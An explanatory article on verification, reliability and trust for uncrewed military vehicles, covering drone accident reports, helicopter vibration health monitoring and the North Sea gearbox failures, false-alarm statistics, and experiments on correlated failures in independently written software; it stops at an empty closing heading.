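# Verifying and Trusting Autonomous Military Vehicles: Testing, Reliability and Health Monitoring

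## What verification, validation, reliability and trust mean for a vehicle without a crew

Armed forces use aircraft, ships and ground vehicles that carry nobody. People steer some of them remotely, while others steer themselves for part or all of a mission. Whoever sends such a vehicle out needs evidence that it will do what it should when no human can step in. That evidence comes from laboratory tests, field trials, mathematical proof, records of past failures and sensors that track the condition of the vehicle's parts. Engineers and testers describe it with terms such as verification, validation, reliability and trust, and give each a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech.

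A crash in Nevada shows why several terms are needed. On 27 June 2014 a crew from Creech Air Force Base was flying an armed MQ-1B Predator drone by remote control and commanded it to fire a missile from its left wing. Two seconds later the control module in the right wing failed. It drove the right aileron, the hinged surface that rolls the aircraft, fully down and locked it there. The Predator rolled left past 60 degrees, too steep for controlled flight. Four seconds after the failure the crew's data feed froze, and five seconds after that they lost the satellite link. The aircraft hit the ground about nine miles from the base.

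According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss, the crew could not have prevented it, because the other aileron could not deflect in the way needed to cancel the roll. Maintainers had inspected the aircraft that day, and its records showed no open fault that should have grounded it. Nobody examined the module, because a bomb disposal team destroyed it along with the remaining missile. The investigators inferred the module's failure from the warning message, the absence of other faults in the data logs and simulations that reproduced the roll.

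So anything that could have helped had to be in place before take-off. The squadron could have learned from failure statistics how often such modules fail. Analysis and tests of the design could have shown where the aileron ends up when its module fails, whether the aircraft can still fly in that state, and whether it can detect the fault and respond within a second or two. Only measurements on that particular aircraft could have shown whether its module was already deteriorating that morning.

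### Unmanned systems, automation and autonomy

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, together with its control station and the links between them. The definition includes the station and links because problems with either can destroy a working vehicle. In August 2021 a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, overshot its base in North Dakota and crashed nearly seven miles away. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, investigators blamed a workstation that locked up, a pilot and instructor who did not select the proper commands, and another pilot who was slow to sever a control link.

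Automation means that a machine carries out a task by following steps its designers scripted. Autonomy is the ability to choose actions in situations that nobody scripted individually. An accident on 31 August 2025 illustrates the difference. The engine of an MQ-9A Reaper drone failed on the way back to base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft tried to restart its engine five seconds later, and again after almost six minutes, with no command from anyone. These restart attempts were automation. The human crew then looked for a patch of flat, isolated ground and put the aircraft down there. The Reaper would have needed autonomy to pick its own landing place on terrain it had never seen.

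Autonomy describes particular functions more than whole vehicles. An aircraft may choose its own route but leave every decision about weapons to a person. The US military's term "autonomous weapon system" concerns only the weapons decisions. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that it covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Usage outside the official definition is looser. According to a commentary on the website Just Security, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse it with terms for systems under human supervision.

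### Verification, validation, accreditation and test

Verification shows that a system meets its written requirements. Validation shows that a system that meets them does the job its users need in the real environment. Suppose an aircraft's requirements state that an aileron must return to neutral within half a second if its control module fails. Engineers could verify this on a bench by cutting the module's signal and timing the movement. But the requirement might be a poor one, because a neutral aileron might not keep the aircraft level with a missile under only one wing. Validation would include testing that uneven load in a flight trial or a good simulation.

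Written requirements are a weak point for autonomous vehicles. Finn and Scheding (2010), in *UVS Technology Issues*, a book chapter on unmanned military vehicles, note that most software requirements are incomplete and that developers will probably have to specify unwanted as well as desired behaviour. They add that military test grounds differ substantially from the places where forces use these vehicles. A vehicle can therefore pass verification in full when its validation has barely begun. Validation also requires more than safety, because a vehicle that harms no one may still fail to find its target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, an undated web page, calls for testing competence at mission tasks as well as safety.

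Accreditation is a responsible authority's decision to accept a system, or a simulation that testers rely on, for a stated purpose. The authority judges that the existing evidence suffices for that purpose, but adds no new evidence. Finn and Scheding ask how many hours, and under what conditions, a ground vehicle should run before anyone accepts that it will not lose control. They also note that the instruments testers normally mount on a vehicle can be impractical for a small robot built to enter a sewer, because they can be bigger than the robot.

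Military organisations gather much of the evidence through developmental and operational tests. Engineers use developmental tests while they are still designing the system to find faults and compare performance with the specification, usually under controlled conditions. In operational tests, military users try out a production-like system under realistic conditions. Developmental testing mostly serves verification and operational testing mostly serves validation, though each contributes to both. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required weapons with autonomous functions to undergo both kinds of test, as well as verification and validation of their hardware and software. The department reissued the directive in 2023.

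### Trust, trustworthiness and two ways to fail

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that reliance. The two can differ. Finn and Scheding note that users frequently trust equipment that is malfunctioning and mistrust equipment that is working correctly. A person whose trust matches the system's trustworthiness on each task has calibrated trust. For example, a driver with calibrated trust in a robotic truck might let it follow a convoy on a paved road but take over at a river crossing. Testing can change what people know about a vehicle's trustworthiness, but whether their trust changes accordingly depends, among other things, on how well they can predict what the vehicle will do.

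How much trust a vehicle deserves depends on how it can fail. It may stop working, as when an engine stops, a radio goes dead or a wheel jams, or it may act wrongly while its engine runs and its controls respond. A Global Hawk failed in the second way in June 2017, when it broke up in flight over California. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* (2018) attributes the loss to trouble with one of the aircraft's navigation devices, which led it to fly faster than its structure could withstand. Finn and Scheding describe a milder case from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. A vehicle that had been performing perfectly well left the course without warning and almost hit a building before people in a chase vehicle triggered its emergency stop.

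An emergency stop works well on a closed course but is less useful in combat, where there may be no chase vehicle, or for an aircraft, which cannot simply stop. A wrong action is also harder to notice than a breakdown, because a vehicle's diagnostics may show no faults while it heads to the wrong place. People can cause failures too. The Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch quotes, includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

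### Reliability as a probability

Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers commonly calculate it from the mean time between failures, or MTBF, which they estimate by dividing total operating hours by the number of failures. Ten failures in 2,000 hours give an MTBF of 200 hours. The standard formula for the probability of getting through t hours is

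R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF).

It assumes a constant failure rate, λ. A system that still works has a probability of about λ·dt of failing in the next short interval dt, however long it has already run. The fraction of systems still working, R(t), therefore falls at a rate proportional to itself, which gives R(t) = exp(−λt). The average time to failure, the MTBF, is then 1/λ.

If a drone has an MTBF of 200 hours, its chance of finishing a 20-hour mission is exp(−20/200) = 0.905, or about 90%. A unit that flies a hundred such missions should expect failures on nine or ten of them. The drone's chance of flying 200 hours without a failure is only exp(−1), or 37%, though people sometimes take an MTBF of 200 hours to mean that it will last that long.

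Finn and Scheding expected endurance to grow from hours to weeks or even months, and argued that reliability must at least keep pace. On a week-long mission of 168 hours, the same drone would have a 43% chance of success. Restoring that to 90% would take an MTBF of about 1,600 hours, eight times the original figure. The crew of a ship or truck can often repair a fault on the way, but, as Finn and Scheding point out, an uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard to change a flat tyre.

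Assuming a constant failure rate simplifies the calculation, but it can mislead, because it implies that an old vehicle in working order is as likely to finish its next mission as a new one. Engineers generally expect higher failure rates just after assembly or major repair, when defects in parts and workmanship appear, and again late in life, when parts wear out. A Predator that crashed in August 2017, after a failed electrical cable sent its left tail surface to full deflection, had accumulated 23,691 flight hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on that accident. The Reaper in the August 2025 accident was on its first flight after a complete engine change, and it flew normally for 19 hours before a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit starved the engine. Two accidents cannot show that either aircraft was in a phase of higher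 failure rates, but they illustrate why an analyst should consider that possibility before applying the formula.

A common alternative, the Weibull distribution, replaces the exponent with −(t/η)^β, where η sets the time scale. It reduces to the formula above when β is 1, and the failure rate rises with age when β is greater than 1. The exponential version tends to work best for a complex machine whose many parts differ in age because maintainers replace them as they fail.

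### Why hardware and software fail differently

Hardware suits this kind of statistics. Metal fatigues, bearings wear and wires chafe. Nobody can predict exactly when one bearing will fail, but large numbers of similar bearings under similar loads fail in a fairly predictable pattern. Wear can also leave traces before a part fails. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design* describes a Reaper whose September 2018 oil sample contained metal particles from a failing compressor bearing. The sample reached the laboratory late, and the aircraft crashed in the meantime. Other parts fail without any sign that investigators can find afterwards. For example, the records and logs of the Predator in Nevada showed no earlier anomaly that could explain its loss.

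Software does not wear out. Finn and Scheding explain that it almost always fails because of a latent design error, one present from the start that causes a failure only in certain circumstances. Those circumstances may arise at irregular times, so the failures can look random, but their frequency depends on where the vehicle goes and what it meets there. A failure rate measured in calm weather on a familiar range is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in a storm at sea.

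The difference between hardware failures and design errors matters most for backups. If a flight computer's hardware has a 9.5% chance of failing on a mission, two computers that fail independently have less than a 1% chance of both failing. But if both run the same program, a design error in it can make them fail at the same moment on the same input, so the second computer gives almost no protection against that error. Separate teams can write different programs for the two computers, at extra cost, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

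Repairing software also differs from repairing hardware. A mechanic who replaces a broken actuator usually restores the aircraft to its earlier state, but a programmer who corrects a fault changes the design slightly and may introduce a new fault. Hours of successful running before an update are therefore weaker evidence of reliability after it. Finn and Scheding argue that greater automation makes the vehicle less vulnerable to its operator's mistakes but more vulnerable to its designer's. It is hard to determine how many hours of testing are needed to find the designer's mistakes.

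### What a remote operator cannot sense

A pilot on board also detects faults. *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared what pilots perceive in the cockpit with what reaches a control station. Most of the jet engine failures in the study come with a distinct bang, and many also shake the aircraft or swing its nose to one side. Pilots feel changes in the resistance of the controls. They can also smell fire. The crew of Swissair Flight 111, which crashed in 1998, smelled smoke three minutes before they saw any. A remote pilot who is out of sight of the aircraft learns about its condition only from electronic displays.

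Unlike a reading on a display, these lost cues, such as sound and vibration, can alert a pilot who is looking elsewhere. The senses also reinforce one another, so a pilot who hears a bang, feels a shudder and sees a gauge fall can diagnose the problem faster than from the gauge alone. Finn and Scheding give the example of an actuator malfunction, which a pilot may see, hear and feel, but which a remote operator may see only as a disturbance in the camera picture.

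Williams points out that the inner ear also misleads pilots, and cites an estimate that spatial disorientation accounts for 5 to 10% of general aviation accidents, 90% of them fatal. An operator on the ground avoids most of those illusions, but Williams also cites an analysis in which a mistaken sense of the aircraft's location or attitude played a part in 10% of unmanned aircraft accidents.

Better displays can give a remote operator some of the missing information if the link holds and somebody is watching. Neither condition is safe to assume with greater autonomy, so the vehicle has to sense its own state. A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) uses sensors and software to track a vehicle's condition and the loads it has undergone, which helps detect faults and guide maintenance. On an uncrewed vehicle, it might detect some of what a pilot on board would see, hear or feel, and it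 might keep providing evidence about each vehicle long after the tests have ended.

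## Health and usage monitoring in helicopters, from 1986

Engineers first developed health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) for crewed helicopters. A helicopter's engines drive its main rotor through a gearbox that has no backup, and a single broken gear can make the aircraft impossible to fly. It is therefore very important to find damage inside the gearbox before it breaks.

On 6 November 1986 a Boeing Chinook was carrying 44 passengers and three crew from the Brent oil field to Sumburgh in Shetland. The Chinook has two rotors with overlapping blades, and gears keep the blades from colliding. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 18540*, a user-edited accident record, a ring gear in the forward transmission failed, the rotors fell out of sync and the blades cut through the aircraft. Forty-five of the 47 people aboard died. The record lists as causes a test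 programme wrongly accepted as adequate and an inspection programme that failed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) recommended, among other things, that the regulator report on its progress towards requiring condition monitoring.

Before the crash, a working group at the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), had concluded that monitoring was particularly relevant to transmissions and rotors, and that helicopters already in service could benefit too. In 1986 the government and the offshore oil operators agreed to join the CAA in funding a £1.6 million research programme. The equipment of the day probably would not have saved the Chinook. In a parliamentary answer in July 1987, a transport minister passed on the CAA's advice that no available electronic monitor could have detected that type of fault before failure (Hansard, *HC Deb 08 July 1987 vol 119 c139W*). Trials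 were under way on a Super Puma helicopter that carried oil workers from Aberdeen.

The CAA made vibration monitoring compulsory in June 1999 for British-registered passenger helicopters in the transport category with more than nine passenger seats. The AAIB's *Air Accident Report* (2011) on a later gearbox failure gives this date and describes in detail how one such system worked.

### From vibration to maintenance action

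The helicopter in that report, a Super Puma registered G-REDL, carried a system called EuroHUMS. Its 18 accelerometers measured vibration at points around the engines, gearboxes and shafts. Tachometers measured how fast the shafts turned. Magnetic plugs called chip detectors caught metal particles in the oil, and any particle big enough to bridge two contacts closed an electrical circuit.

Gears vibrate at frequencies that engineers can calculate. A gear with 40 teeth that turns 50 times a second produces vibration at 40 × 50 = 2,000 cycles per second as its teeth meet those of its neighbour. A cracked tooth adds a disturbance once per turn, or 50 times a second. A gearbox contains many gears and bearings, so each accelerometer picks up a mixture of their vibrations.

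Signal averaging isolates the vibration of one shaft. The computer uses the tachometer to divide the recording into complete turns of that shaft, lines the turns up and averages them point by point. Vibration that repeats on every turn, such as that from the cracked tooth, remains. Random noise falls by a factor of the square root of the number of turns, so averaging 100 turns cuts it to a tenth. Vibration from shafts that turn at other speeds largely cancels out. The method does not suit bearings, because their vibration does not keep in step with the shaft and averaging would remove it along with the noise. EuroHUMS left bearing signals unaveraged, which made them harder to pick out.

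Software then reduces each signal to condition indicators. One indicator may measure the total energy of the vibration, another the energy at the tooth-meshing frequency, and a third how much one tooth's vibration differs from that of the others. Vibration also changes with speed and load, so EuroHUMS took most of its readings in steady cruise. A complete sweep of the gearbox took about 30 minutes.

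An indicator is of little use without a threshold for judging it. The International Helicopter Safety Team's *Health and Usage Monitoring Systems Toolkit* (2013), a guide for helicopter operators, describes two kinds. Fixed thresholds are often based on averages for healthy components, while learned thresholds are calculated by the system from a running period on the aircraft. On the EC225, a newer Super Puma, learned thresholds depended on the mean and standard deviation of readings from, typically, the last 25 flight hours, according to the AAIB's *Report on the accidents to Eurocopter EC225 LP Super Puma* (2014). An alert normally required two of five consecutive readings to exceed the threshold. If a healthy part had a 1% chance of exceeding it on any one reading, and the readings were independent, the chance of two or more in five would be only about 0.1%. A loose sensor can still cause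 false alerts, because its bad readings occur close together. The rule also delays a genuine alert until the second high reading.

Maintenance staff transfer the data to a ground computer, which shows any alerts. An amber alert calls for closer observation, and a red one calls for action before the next flight. Staff also look at trends, since a steady rise can reveal damage before a reading crosses any threshold. The International Helicopter Safety Team advises staff to rule out a faulty measurement first, by checking the sensor's mounting, wiring and connectors and comparing readings from other sensors. If the measurement is sound, they may inspect the part, replace it, or put the aircraft on "close monitoring", which typically means downloading the data at least every 10 flight hours.

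### Adding up fatigue damage

Usage monitoring records the loads a part has undergone rather than looking for signs of damage. Metal that survives a load once may crack after thousands of repetitions, and heavier loads use up its life faster. Engineers commonly add up the damage with Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of times the part has undergone the first level of load, and N₁ is the number of times it could undergo that load alone before failing. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. An invented rotor part might have the following year:

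| Load | Cycles to failure (N) | Cycles flown in a year (n) | Damage (n/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard manoeuvre | 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 |
| Moderate manoeuvre | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Gentle manoeuvre | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.25 |

At this rate the part would last four years. The same part on an aircraft that flies 1,500 hard manoeuvres a year would accumulate 0.35 a year and last less than three years. In practice, operators retire parts well before D reaches 1 to allow for variation in the metal's strength. An operator without usage records has to assume harsh use for every aircraft, and so discards good parts from those that fly gently.

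Miner's rule ignores the order of the loads, although an early heavy load may start a crack that lighter ones then extend. More seriously, the values of N hold only for the kind of failure engineers tested or calculated. For example, the designers of the gear whose failure destroyed G-REDL had considered fatigue in its teeth and calculated an unlimited life. The manufacturer then set a limit of 6,600 flying hours because similar gears had worn in service. The gear failed after 3,623 hours from a crack that had started at or near the surface where its bearing rollers ran, which counting loads on the teeth would not have predicted.

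### Why most alarms can be false

Health monitoring can in principle catch a failure that nobody foresaw, but serious faults are rare, which makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose a fault is present on 1 flight in 10,000, and the monitor detects 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy flights. Over 100,000 flights, it would detect 9 of the 10 faults and raise about 100 false alarms on the other 99,990 flights. Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

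Reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are real far more than improving detection does. Catching every fault would raise that share only to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. But a HUMS checks many indicators, so false alarms add up. If it tested 100 independent indicators on every flight, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, nearly 10% of healthy flights would produce at least one false alarm.

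A second, independent check helps much more. Suppose engineers follow every alarm with an inspection that confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly rejects 1% of sound parts. Of the 109 alarms, the inspection would confirm about 8 real ones and 1 false one, so almost 90% of confirmed alarms would be real. This is the practical reason to examine chip detectors and neighbouring sensors before removing a gearbox. However, a careless or misdirected inspection can lead engineers to dismiss a real warning.

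### The gearbox failures of 2009 and 2016

On 1 April 2009 the main rotor came off the helicopter G-REDL over the North Sea, killing all 14 passengers and both pilots. One of a set of eight planet gears in its gearbox had broken up. Planet gears turn on their own axes while they travel around the inside of a fixed ring gear. A piece of the broken gear became trapped against the ring gear and split the gearbox casing.

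The only early sign was a metal particle. On 24 March EuroHUMS recorded 667 warnings from a chip detector near the planet gears, but the ground computer showed no alert because the aircraft's data card had not closed down properly. The engineers did see further warnings on 25 March. One engineer found a particle 2.88 mm long on the detector and thought it unremarkable, because maintainers had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and such work often left particles behind.

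At the same time the engineers noticed an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear and telephoned the manufacturer about it. The manufacturer later traced this false alarm to the ground computer. During the calls the manufacturer's specialist came to believe that the particles had come from another part of the gearbox. Nobody followed the procedure that called for opening the planet gear module. The engineers identified the particle as plating, which the manual described as unimportant, and cancelled a plan to replace the gearbox. Laboratory examination after the accident showed that the particle had come from the bearing surface of the gear that failed.

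For the next 31 flying hours the operator inspected the detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen and found nothing more. A growing crack sheds few particles, but the designers had expected a failing planet gear to flake slowly and shed many. They had also added a ring of magnets to protect the gears below from debris, and these magnets caught particles before they could reach the main detector.

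Vibration monitoring gave no usable warning, as no relevant indicator exceeded a threshold. After the accident, the manufacturer's design office calculated extra indicators from the raw signals. Two had risen in the final weeks, but the office's experts judged that they would not have recommended any maintenance. The AAIB also found that a misassigned accelerometer and wrong speed ratios had made some bearing indicators invalid. These errors probably did not change the outcome, since a review of all known cases of flaking on the outer bearing surface of this type's planet gears, up to August 2010, found no change in vibration in any of them.

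The likely reason is that the bearing travels around the gearbox inside its gear, so the path from the bearing to a fixed sensor changes constantly. Bearing vibration is also weak and fades quickly with distance. The maker warned in its training notes that useful signals become less likely when the sensor is more than one bearing diameter away. EuroHUMS assigned a single accelerometer to two whole stages of planet gears.

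The pilots had no more warning than a remote operator would have had. The co-pilot reported the helicopter serviceable about three seconds before the oil pressure collapsed. The chip detector near the planet gears had registered metal three minutes earlier, but it had no warning light in the cockpit.

Seven years later an EC225, registered LN-OJF, lost its rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), by the Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN), also traces the loss to a fatigue fracture in a second-stage planet gear. The cracks began at a tiny surface pit and grew undetected beneath the surface. The AIBN found that they developed within at most 260 flight hours. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Planet gears implicated in Norway helicopter crash*, the investigators had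 already concluded in a preliminary report that existing warning systems, compulsory or supplementary, were unlikely to detect a fracture that grew this way.

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, says in *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway* that the first investigation could not establish the root cause of the gear's fatigue, because several parts were never recovered. After the second accident, the manufacturer changed the gears and, as Vertical reports, added a magnetic plug that collects particles from the full flow of oil. The plug addresses the shortage of debris reaching the detectors, but it still works only if the crack sheds particles.

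### The ditchings of 2012

Two EC225s came down in the North Sea in 2012, G-REDW in May and G-CHCN in October. In each, a fatigue crack ran right around a vertical shaft that drove the gearbox's oil pumps, and the gearbox lost its main lubrication. The crews switched on an emergency system that should have let them reach the nearest airport. According to the AAIB's *G CHCN Safety Recommendation Document*, a warning then indicated that this system had failed too, and they had to land on the water. Nobody was seriously injured.

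An indicator had been rising in both aircraft. It tracked the meshing of the teeth on the shaft's bevel gear, which produces a comparatively strong vibration in step with the shaft. On G-REDW, the indicator crossed the amber threshold 4.62 flying hours before the oil pressure fell. On G-CHCN, it crossed the amber threshold 4.75 hours before the pressure fell and the red threshold 3.63 hours before.

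The engineers responsible for G-REDW saw the first alert on the evening before the accident. Following the manual's flow chart, they examined the accelerometer and replaced a washer that might have caused a bad reading. The next morning's flight produced amber alerts on two indicators. They checked a chip detector, found it clean, sent a report to the manufacturer and released the helicopter on 10 hours of close monitoring, again in line with the flow chart. The helicopter ditched before the operator's specialist could speak to the manufacturer. The manufacturer later told the AAIB that it would have advised finishing the first 10-hour cycle before deciding whether to inspect the gearbox internally or replace it.

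Nobody saw the alert for G-CHCN. After the May accident, the manufacturer had recommended closer monitoring, but only for shafts within a range of serial numbers that did not include G-CHCN's. The helicopter's operator went back to downloading the data once a day. The readings crossed both thresholds on the morning of 22 October, and the helicopter left on its last flight before anyone had downloaded them.

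A warning is useful only if someone can read it, decide what to do and act before the part fails. If downloads happen every 10 flight hours, at times unrelated to the fault, a warning period of 4.6 hours will contain a download in only 46% of cases. Downloading after every two-hour flight would catch the change each time and leave at least 2.6 flying hours before failure. The response must also fit within the time left, so a rule that calls for 10 hours of close monitoring is inadequate for a crack that can cause failure in less than five.

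Blake (2017) describes a similar accident in December 2016, when a bearing failed and a helicopter lost control of its tail rotor 4.5 flight hours after its HUMS first recorded an exceedance. The operator had downloaded the data on the evening of 27 December and released the aircraft to service. The case shows that vibration monitoring can detect a failing bearing. It works well on tail drive shaft bearings, for example, where engineers can mount a sensor close by.

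Design and maintenance rules therefore explain much of the difference between the accidents. The planet gears were damaged where the sensors could barely detect it, so faster downloads of vibration data would not have helped. The shafts produced a clear signal, and operators could have prevented both ditchings by grounding the aircraft at the second alert or reading the card before the next flight.

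### How a monitor earns maintenance credit

Operators have mostly used HUMS as an extra source of advice. Engineers still inspect and overhaul parts at fixed intervals, so an inspection may find a fault that the monitor misses. Maintenance credit is permission to use the monitor's results to replace or change one of those scheduled tasks, for example by inspecting a bearing less often. The monitor may then be the only safeguard left, so regulators ask for stronger evidence.

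The British CAA's guidance *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system* refers to the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 29-2C for applications of this kind. Under the circular, an applicant for credit first works out what would happen if the monitor gave a wrong result. The whole system, from the sensor to the ground computer, must then meet a standard that matches the severity of that outcome. The applicant must also show that the indicator responds to the fault in question, and the evidence can come from tests on deliberately damaged parts as well as from experience in service.

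Damaged parts are useful for testing monitors because faults are rare in flight. To be 95% confident that a monitor detects at least 90% of faults, an engineer needs it to detect 29 faults in a row, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. With a fault on one flight in 10,000, that would take about 290,000 flights. False alarms are easier to measure, since about 3,000 healthy flights without one would support a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence. A notch cut by a machinist may not behave like a crack that grew in service, however, so tests on damaged parts show only that the monitor can detect the kinds of fault the testers created.

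CAP 753, the CAA's guidance on vibration monitoring, adds a controlled introduction into service, during which the manufacturer has to show how well the system detects faults and explain its plans for adjusting thresholds and supporting operators. The US Army's handbook for condition-based maintenance is ADS-79. The International Helicopter Safety Team reproduces the handbook's definitions of a false positive, which is a fault that the system indicates but inspection does not find, and a false negative, which is a fault that inspection finds but the system did not indicate.

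Both definitions depend on somebody opening the gearbox, and often nobody passed on the findings. The 2009 investigation found no formal process for telling operators what the workshop had discovered in parts removed because of an alert. The manufacturer did not routinely examine planet gears rejected for flaking, because it believed such damage could not endanger the aircraft. Its laboratory did examine a gear removed in 2005, but missed cracks that were found only after the G-REDL accident. The CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring* (2018) records that the CAA changed its guidance, following an AAIB recommendation, so that operators promptly receive reports of workshop findings.

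The International Helicopter Safety Team cites studies in which HUMS detected about 70% of the failure modes that occurred on the components it was designed to monitor. The figure excludes components it does not monitor. The team also reports that parts for US Army helicopters with HUMS cost 12–22% less per flight hour from 2007 to 2009, and credits the programme with preventing three accidents of the most serious class. The savings are easier to measure than the prevented accidents, which depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the programme.

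### Predicting failures and learning what is normal

Prognostics goes beyond detecting damage to estimate how long a part will last. Bechhoefer (2023) models fatigue crack growth with a power law, fits the curve to the trend of a health indicator, and extends it to a limit to estimate the remaining useful life. The method needs an indicator that responds to the damage and enough readings to fit a curve before the part fails. Readings from G-REDL's planet gear showed no such trend, and those from the shafts that failed in 2012 showed one for only a few hours.

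The F-35, a single-seat US fighter, was the most ambitious military attempt to build maintenance around such predictions. Its prognostics and health management system was meant to find faults, trace each one to a replaceable part and order the work. The Pentagon's operational test office reported repeatedly during the 2010s that the diagnostics were immature and raised far too many false alarms. Maintainers had to run further tests to check whether a reported fault was real, and they sometimes did unnecessary work or relied on the manufacturer's staff.

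Machine learning is another way to set the alarm. An early study for the regulator (the CAA), *A Demonstration of the Feasibility and Performance of an Intelligent Management System*, tried unsupervised learning, in which software looks for unusual patterns without labelled examples of faults. This suits gearboxes because they rarely fail, so most of the available data comes from healthy flights. The CAA wanted the technique to be used at first only alongside existing analysis, to pick out data for a human analyst.

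Between 2004 and 2009, GE Aviation developed software for the CAA that learned from a fleet's data how the indicators for each component normally behave together, and scored new flights by how far they departed from that pattern. A combination of readings can therefore stand out even when each one is below its own threshold. In two in-service trials, the method found more helicopter problems and faulty sensors than conventional thresholds did. Someone still had to choose the score that would raise an alarm, and because faults are rare, false alarms could still outnumber real ones.

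The AAIB then asked GE Aviation to run the method on the data from G-REDL. The failing gear and its bearing fitted well within the fleet's normal pattern, so the analysis found no sign of the coming failure. Software of this kind can detect only faults that affect the condition indicators it learns from.

In late 2025, commercial monitoring still relied heavily on statistical definitions of normal. GPMS, a supplier of monitoring systems, explains in a manual from that November that some thresholds come from the aircraft manufacturer's physical limits, but that often no such limits exist. In those cases, the thresholds mark a significant deviation from normal behaviour. GPMS describes deciding how to respond to a finding as risk management rather than regulatory compliance.

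## Why testing could not prove software safe, 1986 to 2000

Health monitoring can reveal a worn bearing, but a latent design error in software gives no sign until it causes a failure. Engineers can run the software and count its failures, or try to build a system that tolerates such errors.

N-version programming is an attempt to tolerate software faults. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 10,000, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 100 million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent.

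### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it was accepted, and each had a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

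Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of cases with joint failures would have been only about 127.

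About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but produces errors when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. That omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Some faults also appeared in programs from both universities.

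The experiment had limits. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson answered that a real project would probably duplicate only its most critical functions, which can be about that small. They also noted that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Later experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding.

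Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give one reason why programs written separately still fail together, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. In general, if an input's difficulty is the probability that a version fails on it, the probability that both versions fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. This equals the independent figure only if every input is equally hard.

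### Consequences for redundant flight computers

The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps. The system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. This method catches an error that only one program makes, but misses one that both make in the same way. It also requires a fallback once the system disconnects. The A310's crew had backup procedures for continuing the flight, whereas an uncrewed aircraft would need another onboard controller to take over.

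Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how much the estimated reliability of voting among software versions depends on assuming that the versions fail independently. They took three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run. If the failures are independent, the chance that voting fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

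Testing cannot easily settle which figure is right. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no coincident failure, even though the true rate would be more than 300 times what independence implies. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton showing that using different versions may still give useful gains without independence. But an engineer cannot calculate the reliability of the voting system by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

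Now that language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, researchers are again asking whether the versions fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a way to measure whether programs from 12 models fail on the same inputs. Models trained on similar text could well make the same mistakes.

### How many failure-free hours are enough

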